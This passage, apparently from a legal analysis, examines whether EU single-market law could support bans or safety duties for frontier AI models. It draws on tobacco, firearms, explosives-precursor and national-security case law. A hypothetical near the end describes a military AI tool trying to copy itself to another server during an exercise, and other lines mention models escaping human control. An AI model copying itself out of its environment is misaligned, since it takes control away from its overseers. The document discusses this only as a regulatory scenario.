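The legislature won all these cases, largely because the Court of Justice gave it wide discretion. Under Article 114, the legislature may choose the method of harmonisation, particularly in technically complex fields. Poland wanted a list of permitted or prohibited flavourings instead of the general definition. The Court saw advantages in the definition, because manufacturers could quickly make a list obsolete or find ways around it. The directive also allowed the Commission to decide whether a particular product was covered, and to set maximum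 levels for an additive once at least three member states had prohibited products because of it.

The Court is similarly lenient about proportionality and objects only to manifestly inappropriate measures. The legislature must still base its choice on objective criteria and consider whether its aims justify the economic harm.

The precautionary principle allows authorities to take protective measures before scientists have established whether a risk is real or how serious it is. The treaty mentions the principle only for environmental policy, but the Court applies it to health too. In *Pillbox v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), it held that the "identified and potential risks" of electronic cigarettes required the legislature to act in line with the principle. Delhomme notes that the 2018 snus judgment extended the principle from doubts about whether a product is dangerous to doubts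 about whether a policy will work. Nobody could be sure that legalising snus would save smokers' lives, so the legislature could keep the ban.

In 2002 the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk. Some scientific evidence must support the concern, even if that evidence is incomplete.

The principle helps justify a strict law, but the law must still pass the internal market test. If no member state had acted on a catastrophic risk or was likely to, Article 114 would not let the EU ban the product responsible, however strong the evidence.

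### A worked example: a ban on models above a capability threshold

Suppose the EU prohibited developers from placing on the market any model that scores above a set threshold in tests of dangerous capabilities. The tests might measure whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, or guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. Developers could still sell models below the threshold in every member state. The law would resemble the tar limit more than the snus ban, because trade in models would continue under a common condition.

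**National differences.** The snus cases suggest that bans on frontier models in two or three member states could be enough for the EU to legislate, provided that the bans obstructed trade and more were likely. An international agreement recommending limits on these models would strengthen the case if it left governments to choose their own methods. The EU would not have to show separate national disputes about cyberattacks and pathogens if it could show that models above the threshold form a class with similar risks. Showing this would be difficult if the threshold measured general ability, because a model that is excellent at mathematics or translation need not be dangerous. A threshold based on specific dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend.

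The EU might not need to wait for national bans if it added the threshold to the AI Act. In the 2002 case, the tobacco companies argued that an earlier directive had already fixed the tar limit for every member state, so no new national limits could arise to justify lowering it. The Court of Justice answered that the legislature must be free to adapt a common rule when circumstances or public attitudes change, even without new scientific findings. The same reasoning could support tightening the AI Act where it already bars member states from making their own rules. A developer would reply that lowering a tar limit is a smaller step than banning a model that existing law allows companies to sell.

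The legislature would need more than a theoretical account of how a catastrophe might happen, though it would not have to prove that one was likely. Test results that other laboratories had reproduced would help, as would incidents in which models had used the capabilities in question. An assessment that governments had adopted by consensus would be especially valuable. In the flavour cases, the Court gave the WHO guidelines particularly high evidential value because they reflected the best available science and the EU and its member states had agreed to them. The harms of tobacco are far better documented than those of any AI model, so the EU would have to rely more heavily on precaution than it did for tobacco.

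A court would ask whether a milder measure would reduce the same risk equally well. A developer could propose filters that block dangerous requests, access limited to customers whose identity it has checked, or an outside test of its safeguards before release. Checking customers might work nearly as well as a ban if the main danger is that strangers misuse the model, but much less well if the danger is that the model acts against its users' wishes. Customer checks would also fail once a developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, because nobody can recall them. A ban on publishing weights would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on all access.

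The timing of a ban also matters. In the snus cases, the Court let the legislature stop a harmful product from becoming widely used, and accepted stricter treatment because the product was new. The Advocate General in the 2018 case pointed out that banning cigarettes, by contrast, would drive large numbers of smokers to the black market. A threshold set above every model now on sale would resemble the snus ban. A threshold that removed models that many companies already relied on would be harder to justify, and would probably need a transition period like the one for menthol.

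A total ban would be most open to challenge because it would also block a model's benefits, which might include finding software flaws before criminals do or speeding up medical research. A charity made a similar argument in 2018, when it claimed that the ban on snus deprived smokers of a safer alternative, and it lost. But the Court could point to uncertain benefits and to other ways of quitting, and a developer might have much clearer evidence of what its model can do. The ban would be more likely to survive if the law let a developer sell a model above the threshold once it had shown that its safeguards work. The Court has said that the EU may make access to the market subject to conditions.

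### Models served from abroad

Article 114 covers services as well as goods, so a ban could apply whenever a company offers a model to customers in the EU, even if the model runs on a computer in Texas. The EU's power to impose a ban therefore depends less than it may seem on whether customs officers can stop the product, as they can with packaged tobacco.

The argument in the tobacco cases that national laws obstruct trade relied on heavy trade between member states. Selling a frontier model directly from Texas to Lyon is not trade between member states, but the EU could point instead to companies that build products on these models. If Austria banned a model and Italy did not, an Italian firm whose accounting software ran on it could not sell that software in Austria.

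People in the EU could also evade the ban by disguising their location. The nearest precedent is the 2014 directive, which let member states prohibit consumers from ordering tobacco from sellers in other countries and set common rules, including registration of the sellers, where these sales remained legal. In *Philip Morris*, the Court of Justice upheld these rules as a way to stop people from circumventing the directive. By analogy, the EU could require developers to block accounts that they know belong to customers in the EU. Some people would still evade the ban, but that would not make it invalid, since the Court upheld the export cap even though it could not stop cigarette smuggling by itself.

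The export ruling might apply more easily to software than to cigarettes. Suppose a developer in the EU trained a prohibited model and sold it only abroad. A buyer could send a copy back in minutes without passing any border control, so the risk of return would be easier to show. If customers abroad could only send requests to the model, without receiving a copy, the risk would be smaller, and a rule against letting customers in the EU use it might be enough. A limit on models that a developer never intends to sell would need a different justification.

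A more serious difference is that a ban on selling a model would protect people in the EU less directly than a ban on selling cigarettes. Smoking mostly harms the people who buy the cigarettes, whereas a pathogen made with a model's help outside the EU could still reach Europe. A developer could therefore argue that the ban imposes heavy costs without achieving its safety aim. The EU could reply that the ban reduces the number of people who can misuse the model, particularly within its own territory. That would probably be enough under the lenient test in the tobacco cases, but the EU's argument would be much weaker if the same model were freely available for download elsewhere.

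## Firearms and media freedom: single-market laws with other aims

The tobacco rulings allowed the legislature to pass a law mainly to protect health, provided that the law also helped trade. The EU has used the same power to pass laws whose main purpose is to protect security or democracy, covering guns, chemicals that can be made into bombs, and the independence of the press. The gun and chemical laws are closer than the tobacco laws to a law on dangerous AI models, because most of the people they protect never buy the product.

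### The ban on semi-automatic firearms

The EU's common rules on civilian firearms date from 1991, when member states were preparing to abolish checks at their shared borders. Without those checks, each government would have to rely on its neighbours' rules about who could own a gun. The 1991 directive banned private ownership of the most dangerous firearms, required a permit for a second group and a declaration for a third, and set conditions for taking a gun from one member state to another.

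In April 2015, after an attack in Copenhagen, the Commission called for a revision of these rules. It proposed tightening them that November, days after gunmen killed 130 people in Paris. Parliament and the Council adopted the changes in 2017. Only the Czech Republic, Poland and Luxembourg disagreed in the Council, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2020), and three governments are too few to block a law under Article 114.

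The main new rule banned certain semi-automatic firearms, which reload themselves but fire only once per trigger pull. The ban covered automatic weapons converted to semi-automatic, handguns fitted with magazines of more than 20 rounds, long guns fitted with magazines of more than 10, and long guns that fold to less than 60 centimetres. The directive also required a permanent, unique marking on every firearm, partly to help the authorities trace it and partly to ease its movement between countries.

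The Czech Republic asked the Court to annul the directive. It argued that the directive's only aim was to fight terrorism and other crime, and that the ban on semi-automatics had nothing to do with the few market problems the Commission had found. It also relied on Article 84 TFEU, which lets the EU support national crime prevention but rules out harmonisation, and on the member states' responsibility for national security. Poland added that banning the sale of a gun does not help anyone trade in it, which is close to what the Court had said about banning tobacco advertising on ashtrays. The directive's recitals gave the Czech argument some support, because they cited recent terrorist acts and the need to "address the misuse of firearms for criminal purposes" as reasons for the changes.

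### Updating a field that already has common rules

The Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2019, mainly because the EU had already harmonised the field. It held that once a law under Article 114 has removed the obstacles to trade in an area, the legislature must be free to adapt that law to "any change in circumstances or development of knowledge", because it remains responsible for protecting the public interests that the treaties recognise. The Court had applied this principle to health when it upheld the tar limits, and it now applied it to the fight against terrorism and serious crime. Since 1991 the EU had gained many new members, much of it had given up internal border checks, and terrorism and cross-border crime had increased, so the Court found that the legislature had "merely adapted" the old rules.

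The principle makes sense because, without some freedom to update, every safety standard would stay at the level the EU first set.

The Court still looked for a connection with trade, and it found two. First, an evaluation of the old directive had reported that member states differed in how they classified some firearms and applied the European firearms pass, a travel document for gun owners, and that these differences hindered the market. Second, guns endanger the public as well as their users, so governments will let them circulate only if they trust each other's safety rules. On this reasoning, when the EU bans private ownership of some guns, it preserves the trust that trade in the rest depends on.

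The Court relied mainly on a loose argument about trust between member states. The market problems it cited concerned the travel pass and less strictly controlled categories of firearm, and the judges named no government that had lost trust in its neighbours because of rifles with large magazines. In the tobacco advertising case, they had asked whether the ban on advertising on posters and ashtrays helped trade in those products. In the firearms case, they asked whether the directive as a whole, including both old and new rules, was still a law about the market in guns, which is a much easier test for the legislature to pass.

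The ruling presupposes a valid market law in the same field, so it does not support a first EU law on a new danger. The amended law must also still regulate a market. The Court noted that the directive preserved "a limited degree of free movement" for civilian guns. An amendment that turned the directive into a general code on violent crime would fail, because the EU could not have adopted such a code as a new law under Article 114.

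The Court did not discuss Article 84 in its reasoning on the legal basis. This is consistent with the tobacco cases, where a similar exclusion for health did not prevent a market law from protecting health. A fuller answer would still have been useful, because governments and companies can raise the same objection against any AI law that aims to stop criminals.

### The evidence behind the ban

The Czech Republic also complained that the Commission had proposed the directive without assessing its likely impact. The Court accepted that such an assessment is normally a step in making any law with significant effects. But the legislature may omit it if a particular situation requires this and other sources provide enough information. The judges examined only the second condition in detail. They found a full study of the old directive, the Commission's own evaluation, nine further studies on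 matters such as trafficking and mass shootings, and consultations with national authorities, dealers and marksmen. The institutions therefore met the minimum requirement of being able to set out clearly the basic facts they relied on.

Those facts did not have to concern the exact products the EU banned. The Czech government said that people in the country had committed only one offence in ten years with a weapon of the newly banned types, and that it was unintentional. The Court relied on broader research, which had found that gun crime was higher in countries where people held more handguns, and that killers in mass shootings had nearly always used lawfully held guns.

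The Czech Republic proposed milder measures, including better exchange of information between countries and a systematic effort against illegal guns. The Court replied that the studies recommended such measures in addition to stricter rules on access, not as equally effective substitutes. It also gave weight to the exceptions, under which member states could authorise museums, collectors, target shooters and people guarding sensitive sites to have the banned weapons, and could let existing owners keep guns they had lawfully acquired and registered before 13 June 2017.

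### Explosives precursors

Some chemicals used in farming, cleaning or hobbies can also be ingredients in home-made bombs. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) controls the sale and use of these "explosives precursors", and its only legal basis is Article 114.

The legislature gave a market reason and a security reason for the new rules. A 2013 regulation had restricted explosives precursors but let each member state decide whether to give the public access through licences or registration. The resulting differences between national rules were liable to obstruct trade, and criminals could exploit them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) mentions reports of criminals trying to buy precursors online or in member states with more lenient rules.

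The two reasons are more closely connected here than in the firearms case. In a market without internal borders, a bomb-maker can buy materials in the country with the weakest rules, so every other country's safety depends partly on that country. This gives stricter countries a motive to obstruct imports. Under a common rule, no country is more lenient than the others, and that motive disappears.

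The rules work mainly at the point of sale, and the European Parliament and Council combined five elements:

- Members of the general public may not acquire, possess or use listed chemicals above set concentrations.
- A member state may license individuals to use some of these chemicals up to a higher limit, after considering their need, their criminal record and how they will store the substance.
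- A business customer must state its trade and the intended use, and the seller must check that the two fit together and keep the information for 18 months.
- Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. Warning signs include a buyer who cannot plausibly explain what the chemical is for, or who insists on paying in large amounts of cash.
- Member states may not restrict these chemicals further in order to prevent home-made explosives, unless EU law allows it.

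The last element is the guarantee of free movement that the first tobacco advertising directive lacked. A critic could still point to the recital on subsidiarity, which defines the regulation's objective as limiting the public's access to precursors, without mentioning trade. Under the case law, this wording should matter less than what the articles do for trade. But the regulation is only evidence of what the legislature believed it could do under Article 114, and lacks the authority of a judgment.

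### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Commission wants to take a similar approach to biology. Companies make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could request genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. The Commission's proposal for a European Biotech Act (2025) mainly aims to make European biotechnology more competitive, but one of its seven parts concerns misuse and biodefence. The law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes the proposal's screening, recordkeeping and reporting duties for listed "biotechnology products of concern".

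The proposal names Articles 114, 168(4) and 173(3) TFEU as its legal bases. Article 173(3) allows measures to support industrial competitiveness but not to harmonise national laws, and the Commission uses it for an investment scheme. Article 168(4) covers common safety concerns in public health, such as standards for medicines, organs and blood, and measures on animal and plant health. Customers' orders for synthetic DNA do not fit easily into any of these categories, so the duties to screen them probably depend on Article 114.

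The Commission's market argument is that "divergent or absent" national rules on screening raise compliance costs, put some competitors at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. A law based on Article 114 requires national rules that diverge. Absent rules are a weaker ground, unless some states require screening and others do not, because a company in a country without rules can then undercut one that pays for checks.

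Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted the proposal when Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *European biotech act*, described its progress in April 2026.

### Hungary's challenge to the Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act, a regulation adopted in April 2024, is based on Article 114 and governs the media, which are both a business and part of democracy. Among other things, it protects journalists' sources and the independence of public broadcasters, requires media companies to disclose their owners, and sets rules for media mergers and state advertising. Hungary brought an action to annul it in July 2024.

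*Case C-486/24* (2024), a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, summarises Hungary's ten pleas against the act. In the first, Hungary challenges the legal basis, arguing that the act does not really govern the economic side of media services and that its true main objective is to promote democracy and the rule of law. Even if the market were the main objective, Hungary says, the act does not make clear which obstacles it is meant to remove. Hungary also objects that the act enters the fields of culture, criminal law and national security. Article 167(5) TFEU excludes harmonisation for the sake of culture, and Article 84 excludes it for crime prevention.

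The second plea is that member states already regulate these matters adequately, and that a regulation leaves them less freedom than a directive would. The third is that many of the act's concepts are too vague. In the other seven, Hungary challenges particular provisions, which it asks the Court to annul if it will not annul the whole act.

Some of the provisions are much closer to trade than others. A government that advertises only in friendly newspapers gives them an advantage over their competitors, which plausibly distorts competition. Merger rules directly affect investors from other member states. Protecting journalists' sources is harder to defend as a market rule, because a publisher can sell a newspaper abroad whether or not the police may search its reporters' phones. The EU could reply that investors avoid countries where the state interferes with the press, but it would need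 evidence for this.

The firearms ruling would help the EU defend only part of the media freedom act. The act amends an older directive on audiovisual media, so the legislature can argue that it was updating a harmonised field when it set rules for television. Newspapers had no comparable common rules, so the Court may have to apply the market test to their part of the act as it would to the first EU law in a field.

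In January 2026, the organisation Liberties sent the Court an unofficial observation written with academic researchers. It was unofficial because the Court's statute does not allow such groups to intervene in a case between a member state and the EU institutions. Liberties' *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges* defends the act as an important safeguard, calls Hungary's position "legally dubious" and notes that no other EU country shares it. Hungary's isolation is not a strong legal argument against it, since Germany won its 1998 challenge to the tobacco advertising ban although no other government had challenged the ban.

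The case was still pending on 27 January 2026. Viktor Orbán, whose government had brought it, lost the Hungarian election in April 2026. A new government could withdraw the action, and the Court would then not rule on it. The act has remained in force, and in December 2025 the Commission opened an infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with it, as the International Press Institute's *IPI welcomes EU legal action over violations of European Media Freedom Act* (2025) reports.

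### Why the EU's values do not add to its powers

A legislator who struggles to meet the internal market test might hope to rely directly on the EU's founding values. Article 2 TEU lists these values, including human dignity, freedom, democracy and respect for human rights, all of which an AI catastrophe would threaten. The Court gave the article new force in *Commission v Hungary*, a judgment of 21 April 2026.

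The case concerned a Hungarian law of 2021 that, in the name of protecting children, restricted content portraying or promoting homosexuality or gender reassignment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Values of the European Union* (2026), the law violated the freedom to provide services, several rights in the Charter and the EU's data protection rules. The Court also found, for the first time in an action against a member state, a separate breach of Article 2. Such a breach requires a "manifest and particularly serious" violation of the common values, as Verfassungsblog's *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass* (2026) explains.

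The judgment limits what member states may do, but it does not give Parliament and the Council a power to legislate, even by implication. The Court acknowledged that, where the EU has not harmonised the rules, member states have some discretion to decide which content is harmful to minors, as long as they respect the Charter.

The wording of the treaties supports the same conclusion. Under Article 3 TEU, the EU aims to promote its values, but must do so by means that match its powers under the treaties. Article 2 also does not specify who proposes a law, whether Parliament must agree or how many governments must vote for it, all of which a legal basis has to settle. Article 51 of the Charter explicitly provides that the Charter creates no new power for the EU.

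Even commentators who welcome the judgment accept this limit. Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, considers conferral the only limit on the reach of Article 2, and writes in *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, published by the Swedish research institute SIEPS, that the EU must defend its values within its powers. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) who favours a broad role for the Court likewise distinguishes the Court's task from the legislative powers of the political institutions.

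The EU therefore could not rely on Article 2 alone to order a developer to withdraw a frontier model, even if the model endangered lives across Europe. Values can influence a law that has another legal basis, as health influenced the tobacco laws. They may explain why the Media Freedom Act protects journalists so strongly, but they cannot make up for a missing link with trade.

### A worked example: a duty to prevent help with biological weapons

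Suppose the EU amended the AI Act so that a provider could place a general-purpose model on the market only after showing that the model would not significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The provider would have to test the model with expert biologists, add safeguards and check that users could not easily get around them.

The firearms ruling offers good support for this amendment. The AI Act already contains common rules for these models, including rules on systemic risks, so the EU could present the new duty as an update. It could cite the growth in what models can do in biology as the change in circumstances. The danger would fall on the public at large, as it does with guns, and the Court treated safety as essential to the gun market for that reason. Providers that met the duty could offer their models in every member state.

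The 2017 directive's nearest counterpart to a rule on AI safeguards is a provision on alarm and signal weapons, which are made to fire blanks. Because people can convert some of them into real firearms, the directive provides for technical specifications that prevent conversion. Similarly, an AI model may be harmless as sold but dangerous once a user has removed or bypassed its safeguards, so a rule about how well they must resist tampering would be an ordinary kind of product standard.

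The rules on explosives precursors could serve as a model for handling users with a legitimate need. A provider could refuse to give the general public detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but offer it to laboratories that have proved their identity and explained their purpose. This would make the duty easier to defend as proportionate, just as the exceptions for museums and target shooters made the gun ban easier to defend.

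A developer might argue that screening DNA orders would prevent the same harm with less burden. The Court would probably reject that argument, as it did in the firearms case, if experts recommended screening as an additional protection. Screening catches only people who order DNA from a company that screens its orders, but a model could help someone avoid such companies or work with a natural sample.

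The comparison with precursors weakens if the EU also requires AI providers to report suspicious users. A chemical supplier sees a purchase and perhaps a short explanation, whereas an AI provider may hold millions of private conversations. The precursors regulation is not meant to impose a general duty on online marketplaces to monitor. A law with a valid legal basis can also still be annulled on other grounds. In 2014 the Court annulled the directive on storing telecommunications data because it interfered too far with privacy, although the Court had earlier upheld it as a market measure.

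The prohibited product is also much harder to define. The Czech Republic complained that the rules on folding rifles were ambiguous, but the Court replied that the length of a weapon or the capacity of its magazine clearly identified what the directive banned. "Significant help" has no comparable physical measurement. The legislature could reduce the problem by prescribing a test, for example whether people without training in biology perform much better at set laboratory tasks with the model than with an ordinary search engine. The results would also supply some of the basic facts that the Court expects to see. The EU relied on crime statistics for guns, but biological attacks are too rare for it to do the same here.

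The analogy is weakest for a model that a developer uses only inside its own company. The firearms and precursors rules cover possession as well as sale, but the possession rules give weaker support for duties on such models. They mostly concern private individuals, and they are part of a system for controlling goods that people can buy in one member state and carry into another. The precursors regulation's ban on possession does not cover professional users. A model that stays on its developer's servers has not entered trade between member states, so the EU would need a different argument to regulate it under Article 114.

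## The exclusion of national security

Any government would consider biological weapons a threat to national security. Opponents of a law that stops AI models from helping with them could therefore also argue that the treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU should not legislate. The Czech Republic made this argument without success in the firearms case. The AI Act itself also excludes military and security uses. Both limits are narrower than they look, largely because the Court of Justice distinguishes between what a state does itself and what a law requires of companies.

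### The wording of the treaty and the AI Act

Article 4(2) TEU requires the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states, and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaties do not define national security, but the Court did in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on French and Belgian surveillance laws. The Court's definition covers a state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that directly threaten the population, such as terrorism. Starting a pandemic with a model's help would plainly be such an activity.

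The Court separates national security from public security, which includes the everyday work of the police. A threat to national security is unusually serious and is present or foreseeable, whereas crime and unrest are general and permanent risks. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024) finds this distinction hard to apply. EU legislation defines public security in nearly the same terms as the Court defines national security, and a company that puts a product on the market cannot know which kind of threat its customers will later use it against.

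The AI Act covers police use of AI but excludes national security use. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, but explained in a recital that authorities could still generate such material to investigate crime where national law allows it. A system used only for national security would not have needed that exception.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, contains three rules:

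- The act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever body a state entrusts with the work.
- The act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds for any type of entity, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army.
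- The act does not apply to systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes. An example would be an American system that sends satellite analysis to a European army.

The word "exclusively" refers to purposes, and "in so far" means that the act can cover one use of a system and not another. Under Recital 24, a provider that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the act. If the police start using a system built for the army, the act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the system complies. The act does not cover an army's use of a civilian system, according to the end of the recital, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX.

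### Does the exclusion cover models?

The act distinguishes between a model, such as a trained neural network, and a system, the product built around it, such as a chatbot. Article 2, as set out in INNOQ's *Article 2 Scope*, opens by listing providers of AI systems separately from providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market. The duties of frontier developers concern models, but the exclusion for military and security uses mentions only systems.

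Read literally, this means that a developer that licenses a model only to a defence ministry still has to assess the model's systemic risks and answer to the AI Office. There are good arguments for this reading. The legislature used both terms in the same article, so it evidently knew the difference, and the Court interprets security exceptions strictly. A model that can escape human control is also just as dangerous when its only customer is a ministry.

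On the other hand, it would be odd to exclude a finished military system and regulate its main component. The first rule in Article 2(3), which protects the member states' powers over national security, is also not limited to systems. That rule would probably protect the ministry from having to reveal or change what it does with the model. It is unclear whether the rule also frees the company from its own duties, and the Court has not decided this.

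### From passenger lists to phone records

The Court developed its distinction between states and companies in four cases about personal data.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States required airlines to give its customs authorities access to booking data for flights to and from the country. EU privacy law restricted such transfers. In 2004 the Commission therefore declared the American safeguards adequate, and the Council approved an agreement with the United States under the market article, now Article 114. Parliament challenged both decisions and won in 2006 (case C-317/04). The airlines had collected the data to sell tickets, but the Court found that the transfers served public security and the fight against crime. The EU's 1995 data protection directive expressly excluded processing for those purposes from its scope. Since the agreement concerned the same transfers, the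 market article could not be its legal basis.

Ireland sought a similar result when it challenged a 2006 directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, and when, but not what they said. Ireland argued that the directive's main aim was to fight crime, and EU laws with that aim then needed the governments' unanimous agreement. The Court disagreed in 2009 (C-301/06). After the bombings in Madrid and London, several member states had adopted different storage rules, which imposed substantial costs on the companies. The directive covered what companies had to store, while other laws governed how the police could obtain and use the records.

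These two rulings on the EU's power to legislate suggest a limit for AI. The EU can require a developer to keep logs of how people use its model if differing national rules on logs would obstruct trade. But a law on delivering those logs to intelligence services would be much closer to the passenger data agreement.

In the later cases, governments tried to use national security to exempt their own laws from EU rules. Under a 1984 act, British ministers had ordered telecommunications operators to hand over communications data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The United Kingdom relied on the passenger data ruling and argued that EU law could not apply to the agencies' work. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), decided in October 2020, the Court ruled that operators are still subject to EU privacy law when a national law compels them to transmit data, and that EU law did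 not allow such indiscriminate transfers.

On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), the Court ruled that a state may order companies to store everyone's communications data only while it faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be time-limited, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it. If a state collects data itself and imposes no duties on companies, EU privacy law for electronic communications does not apply.

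The Court explained that the passenger data case had come out differently because the 1995 directive was worded to exclude processing for security purposes, whoever carried it out, while the newer privacy law excluded only the activities of the state.

This matters for the AI Act because its exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", which resembles the older wording. Vogiatzoglou sees this as the latest move by member states to get around the Court, and says the provision arguably conflicts with the case law and therefore with the treaties. This may go too far, because in 2020 the Court was interpreting how far particular privacy laws reached, and the EU is generally free to regulate less than the treaties allow. Her argument is stronger for personal data. If a security agency's AI system relies on data that private companies must hand over, EU data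 protection law and the Charter still apply to those companies, even where the AI Act does not.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act is therefore partly a political choice. Parliament and the Council could amend the Act to narrow the exclusion for private contractors without changing the treaties, but they could not amend it to control how an army defends its country.

### Huawei equipment in Estonia

A pending case, *Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24), applies this case law to the security of technology. Elisa Eesti runs one of Estonia's three national mobile networks. According to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*, the company's core network uses equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, but its radio network came from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2022 it applied for permission to use the Huawei equipment, as Estonian law requires. The authorities granted permission only for a limited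 time, mainly because they classed Huawei as high-risk. Estonia judges manufacturers by 12 criteria, such as whether their home country has carried out cyberattacks against EU members.

In her opinion of 19 March 2026, Advocate General Ćapeta considered that a member state may, in principle, exclude equipment because its manufacturer threatens national security, but must still comply with EU law. She cited *Protectus*, a 2024 judgment in which the Court held that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that the Estonian rules fall within a field that the EU regulates, because the EU's telecommunications code already requires network operators to manage security risks.

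According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), the national authorities assess the risk because EU judges lack the necessary technical and political knowledge. The Advocate General says the authorities must still examine the particular equipment and its intended use, and that "a general suspicion" is not enough. In her view, the company can claim compensation only if its burden is disproportionately heavy.

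The opinion does not bind the Court, which had apparently not given judgment by early December 2026. If the judges follow it, a member state could keep a particular AI model out of its power grid or hospitals on security grounds, but it would have to explain what danger the model posed there. The opinion also helps the EU, because it treats security duties on companies as a normal part of market regulation. National authorities may draw on risk assessments by EU bodies when the security interests of the EU and the member state converge.

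### State secrets and Article 346

Article 346 TFEU gives member states two more specific protections. A state does not have to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security. It may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. The Council drew up a list of these products in 1958. The measures must not harm competition in the internal market for products not intended for specifically military purposes.

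The Court reads the second protection narrowly. Italy relied on it to defend buying helicopters that could have both civilian and military uses, and lost in 2008. Jasper Tretow, a German judicial clerk, notes in the Stanford Space Law Society's *The EU Space Act* that the Court required the military use to be beyond question. A general-purpose AI model would rarely meet that standard, since most of its uses are civilian, though a version trained to guide missiles might.

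Only member states can invoke these two protections. A developer cannot use Article 346 to keep its own trade secrets from the AI Office, and the article does not protect the secrets of the United States. If the Commission thinks a government is misusing the article, it can take the government directly to the Court under Article 348, and the Court then rules in private.

### What the EU can require and what needs a government's consent

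**Security of model weights.** Foreign intelligence services have reason to steal the weights of a frontier model, so governments may regard protecting them as a matter of national security. The EU can still require a developer to protect the weights of a model it sells, much as the telecommunications code requires operators to protect their networks. It could set encryption standards or limit how many employees can copy the weights. But it cannot order a national security service to vet those employees or to watch the company's network for foreign spies. A standard that works only with such help depends on the national government's consent.

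**Evaluations that need classified information.** Testers may need classified information to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The EU can require the developer to test the model or let the AI Office test it, but it cannot make France, the only member state with nuclear weapons, write the questions or check the answers. France could volunteer to run the tests itself and share only the results.

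The AI Office would then have to be careful about how it used secret evidence. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, criticises Hungary for basing immigration decisions on secret files whose contents neither the person concerned nor the immigration authority knew. She cites a 2013 judgment in which the Court allowed limits on the right to an effective remedy only where strictly necessary. In September 2026 Advocate General Biondi applied similar principles to companies that Lithuania had excluded from public contracts. According to *Компании могут исключаться из тендеров по соображениям нацбезопасности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, he thought that a company need not see the secret evidence but must learn at least the content of the decision, and that the court reviewing the decision must see everything. If the AI Office banned a model because of a secret test,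 it would therefore probably have to tell the developer more than that the model had failed.

**Threat intelligence.** The EU can require a developer to tell the AI Office what it has discovered itself, such as an attempt to steal its weights or a foreign group using its model to plan cyberattacks, but it cannot require a government to share what its intelligence services have learned. If a member state warns a developer in confidence that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it, the member state could probably rely on Article 346 to keep the warning secret, though the developer would still have to report any intrusion it found on its own servers. If the warning came from the US government, the developer could not rely on Article 346 and might have to choose between breaking EU law and breaking American law.

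Intelligence services may also want information from developers, including users' conversations. A national law that made developers hand over all of those conversations would probably fail for the same reasons as the British orders to telecommunications operators. The Court would have to apply different privacy rules, however, if the developer's service did not count as an electronic communications service.

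**Government access to unreleased models.** The EU can require a developer to give the AI Office access to a model before release, to check that it is fit for the market. It would be much harder to use Article 114 to make the developer give the model to national intelligence services for their own operations. Like the passenger data agreement, such a law would serve the security work of public authorities. A member state could demand access under its own law, but it would have to show that the demand was proportionate if it restricted the company's freedom to provide services or its property rights. The EU also has no general power to inspect a model that a defence ministry has built for its own use, so it would need the ministry's consent.

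### A worked example: one model with two customers

Suppose a French company trains a frontier model and sells it to the public through an app. It also sells the French defence ministry a tool for analysing intelligence. The tool uses the same model with some extra training and runs on the ministry's own servers.

The AI Act applies to the app and to the model behind it. Selling a version to the ministry does not change this, because the company has not placed the model on the market exclusively for defence. The company must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and protect its own copies of the weights. France is responsible for protecting the copy on the ministry's servers.

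The tool falls outside the act if its only purposes are military, defence or national security. The ministry could also subscribe to the ordinary app, and the ministry's use of it for defence would be outside the act too. Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both markets to develop at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the act and one that does not. They would need to do so only if the ministry wanted something the act does not allow. For frontier models, companies would not avoid much regulation by making separate versions, because many of the dangerous capabilities come from the training that both versions share.

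Suppose the tool tries to copy itself to another server during a military exercise, and the AI Office asks the company whether the public model might do the same. The company should have to answer, because the question concerns a product on the market, and member states' responsibility for national security does not cover the safety of a public app. But France could use Article 346 to withhold details of the exercise and the ministry's network. If the company could not explain the fault without revealing those details, the AI Office might have to reproduce the fault in the public model.

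If the ministry later lent the tool to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, that use would fall within the act.

### Is the exclusion too broad?

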